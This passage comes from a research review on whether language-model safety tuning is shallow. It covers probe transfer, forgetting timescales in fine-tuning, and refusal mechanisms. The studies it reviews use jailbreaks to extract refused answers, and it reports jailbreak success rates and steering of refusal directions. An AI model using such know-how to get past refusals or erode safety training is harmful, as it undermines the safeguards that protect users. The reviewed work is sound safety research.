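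Yang and colleagues nevertheless agree that the training is shallow and describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". They expect that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring toxicity back, but they infer this from how thinly DPO spreads its changes and don't test it. The inference isn't compelling, because a change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could also be harder to reverse with a small edit.

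### Answers the tuned model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman applied probes fitted on base models to the tuned versions. They gave the base versions of three models (Gemma 2 in two sizes and Yi-6B) the neutral prompt "This document describes", followed by the name of a country, an occupation, a political leader or an invented person, and recorded the activation at the last token. Separately, they asked the same base model for a number, such as the average IQ of people in that occupation, and fitted a linear regression to predict the model's answer from the activation.

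They then applied the regression to the instruction-tuned version of the model. Because it often refuses such questions, they used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) to obtain its answers. The labels are the models' own answers, and many of the questions have no reliable true answer.

For many attributes, the probes fitted on the base model predicted the tuned model's answers about as well as probes fitted on the tuned model itself. For the larger Gemma model, the tuned-model probes often had correlations of around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. Transfer worked best for countries and was often poor for political leaders and invented people. Shrivastava and Holtzman chart these results without an overall average and summarize them by saying that the probes "sometimes transfer". The most prominent number in their abstract, a correlation above 0.8 for the average IQ of countries,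 comes from probes fitted on the tuned models, so it is not evidence of transfer.

The comparison with refitted probes closes one blind spot, since it would reveal a large rotation. The neutral sentence closes another, because the jailbreak cannot have put the information into the activations that the probe reads. Other choices make the results look somewhat better than they may be:

- They report the best layer for each attribute, which favours lucky results.
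- A correlation, like an AUC, ignores any shift or stretch of the predictions, so the predicted numbers could all be far too high.
- The same entities seem to have served for fitting on the base model and testing on the tuned one. With 222 countries and thousands of coordinates, a probe could partly memorise each country's answer. Its success would still show that the countries' activations had changed little, but not that the model has a direction for IQ.

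The title's phrase "refused knowledge" also fits some attributes better than others. Transfer worked best on two occupation attributes, IQ and the percentage of women. The larger Gemma model refused 80% of the questions about IQ but only 10% of those about the percentage of women, so there was little refused knowledge to recover for the second attribute.

To find out whether the tuned models use this information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare pairs of entities, again with a jailbreak. They ranked the entities by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to 15,000 sampled comparisons per attribute. This gives each entity a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely one entity is to be chosen over the other. For the two attributes just mentioned, these scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the predictions of probes fitted on the tuned model.

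The abstract concludes that the models actively use the information, but a correlation can't establish this. The occupations to which a model assigns a high IQ probably also have high incomes and long training. If the model compared occupations by income, its choices would still correlate with the probe's predictions. Steering along the probe's direction and checking whether the comparisons change would test whether the model uses the information. The paper's discussion is more cautious and expresses only "preliminary confidence".

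The attributes that transferred belong with the high fixed scores in the diagnostic table. This supports the claim that some pretrained information survived instruction tuning, but not the broader conclusion that such training changes only surface behaviour and not the underlying representations. The training must also have changed something inside the model to make it refuse, and these probes weren't trained on labels for that change.

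### How long the fine-tuning lasts

Whether a change looks superficial may depend on when someone measures it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language. Its sentences grow from a single symbol through four levels of rules, and in the main experiment each symbol at every level can expand in six ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sentences that used only three of those six expansions.

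The models soon produced almost none of the deleted expansions, which had made up half of their output, but they still interpreted these expansions correctly in prompts. This ability and the representations behind it deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

This study uses two measures, and neither is a fixed probe from the base model. The first is the similarity between the activations for two sentences that express the same symbol, one with a kept expansion and one with a deleted expansion. The second is a linear probe for the symbol, which Luo and colleagues refitted at each checkpoint on sentences with kept expansions and tested on sentences with deleted ones. Because the probe is refitted, a rotation that affects both kinds of sentence can't lower its score. But a low score means only that the two kinds no longer share a representation, and a probe fitted on the deleted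 expansions might still recover the symbol.

Luo and colleagues also tested the models' own predictions, using sentences whose beginnings contained deleted expansions but whose correct last token followed from kept ones. The prediction error on these sentences stayed near the theoretical minimum at first, then rose at about the same time as the similarity measure fell, so the models had lost some ability to interpret the deleted expansions. This is better evidence that the models use the information than a correlation with a probe is, because predicting these sentences well requires that information.

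The team traced the two phases to different causes. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about η√t. Reaching a distance D therefore takes

t ≈ D/η for a consistent push, and t ≈ D²/η² for accumulated noise

Dividing the learning rate by 3.3 should delay a change of the first kind by a factor of 3.3 and a change of the second kind by a factor of about 11. The deleted expansions disappeared from the output as the first rule predicts, and the representations decayed as the second predicts. Removing the pressure on tokens that were already very unlikely did not change the schedule of this decay. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could prevent it. Long fine-tuning may therefore erode a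 feature that a probe reads even if nothing in the training data works against that feature.

Luo and colleagues also measured how quickly a model could relearn the deleted expansions. From checkpoints early in fine-tuning, it relearned the upper three levels faster than a new model could learn them. From the latest checkpoint, it relearned only the top level faster. But the relearning time started to increase while the linear probe was still almost perfect. This result comes from a single run, so it needs repeating. If it holds, training can become harder to undo before a probe detects any change in the representations.

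It is unclear how much of this applies to safety training, because the fine-tuning only narrowed what the models produced, and safety training also teaches new behaviour, such as refusals. The pattern recurred in a bilingual model with 34 million parameters, which stopped writing French well before step 100 of English-only training but lost its representations of French only later. In two Qwen coding models fine-tuned on formatting conventions, the pattern appeared only in some cases.

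### Evidence for distinct refusal mechanisms

If safety training put the same thin layer on every model, different training methods should produce much the same mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that they do not. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests by three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on example answers;
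- supervised fine-tuning on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is harmful;
- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

A direction was computed separately for each checkpoint by taking the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, using 256 pairs of prompts. In all three models, each training method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions after plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning.

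Activation patching showed that the important components also differed between training methods. In Llama, the largest effect after plain fine-tuning came from an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning it came from the MLP in layer 31, and after ORPO the effects were spread over many MLPs. Resistance to jailbreaks differed as well. In one test on Llama, 65.5% of jailbreaks succeeded against the base model, 34.3% after plain fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO.

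The patching results are stronger evidence than the angle between two directions, which doesn't show how well an old probe would work. In Gemma, the cosine between the plain and ORPO directions fell to 0.72 in the late layers, an angle of 44°. By the cosine rule, a probe moved from one of these checkpoints to the other would keep about 72% of its class separation. Tsatsos measured rotations of up to 35° with little loss in AUC. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a fixed probe, so their results don't rule out that the base model's distinction survived.

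The design also has weaknesses. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the team trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, so comparisons with ORPO are less clean than the one between plain fine-tuning and training with reasoning. The team also calls the difference between harmful and harmless prompts a refusal direction, although it could equally represent harmfulness, especially in a base model with no refusal training. They take positive patching effects at the first layer as a sign that harmfulness concepts come from pretraining, but activations that early contain little beyond the words of the prompt, so swapping them is close to swapping the prompts.

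In *SafeEvo* (2026), safety training seems to have considerably changed an existing refusal mechanism, rather than adding a thin layer or creating a new mechanism. *SafeEvo* identified a refusal circuit, a set of connected components that produce refusal, in the base version of Llama-3-8B and followed it through the first checkpoints of supervised safety training. The similarity between the base circuit and the circuits after several training steps was only about 0.60.

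*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (ICLR 2026) also casts doubt on a separable safety layer. It found no subspace of the weights or activations that governs only safety. Subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations.

This finding is compatible with the studies of refusal directions that *EvalSafetyGap* reviews if a direction can control refusal and also serve other purposes. In those studies, researchers could suppress or amplify refusal by changing a few directions. Overlap doesn't prevent a linear probe from working, because the probe needs only a direction along which the classes differ, and that direction can take part in many other computations.

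### What a successful transfer supports

People who call safety training superficial are right that when a probe trained on the base model still works on the tuned one, this is evidence that the distinction it detects has survived. In the running example, even a score of 0.76 from the fixed probe requires a cosine of 0.5 between the probe and the feature, which is 32 times the typical value for a random direction. A model that had erased the feature and built another in an unrelated direction would almost never produce such a score.

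The main alternative explanation is that the probe relies on the wording of the prompts, which both checkpoints process in much the same way. If the fixed probe clearly outperforms a classifier that uses only the words, that is good evidence that safety training left this distinction in place.

Duan's refitted probes and Laubrock's text probes make it plausible that information commonly stays decodable after post-training. But Laubrock's models also changed their answers while the information stayed decodable, so decodability alone doesn't show that the training was superficial. Minder and colleagues found chat-specific features, which are further evidence that post-training can do more than hide what was already there.
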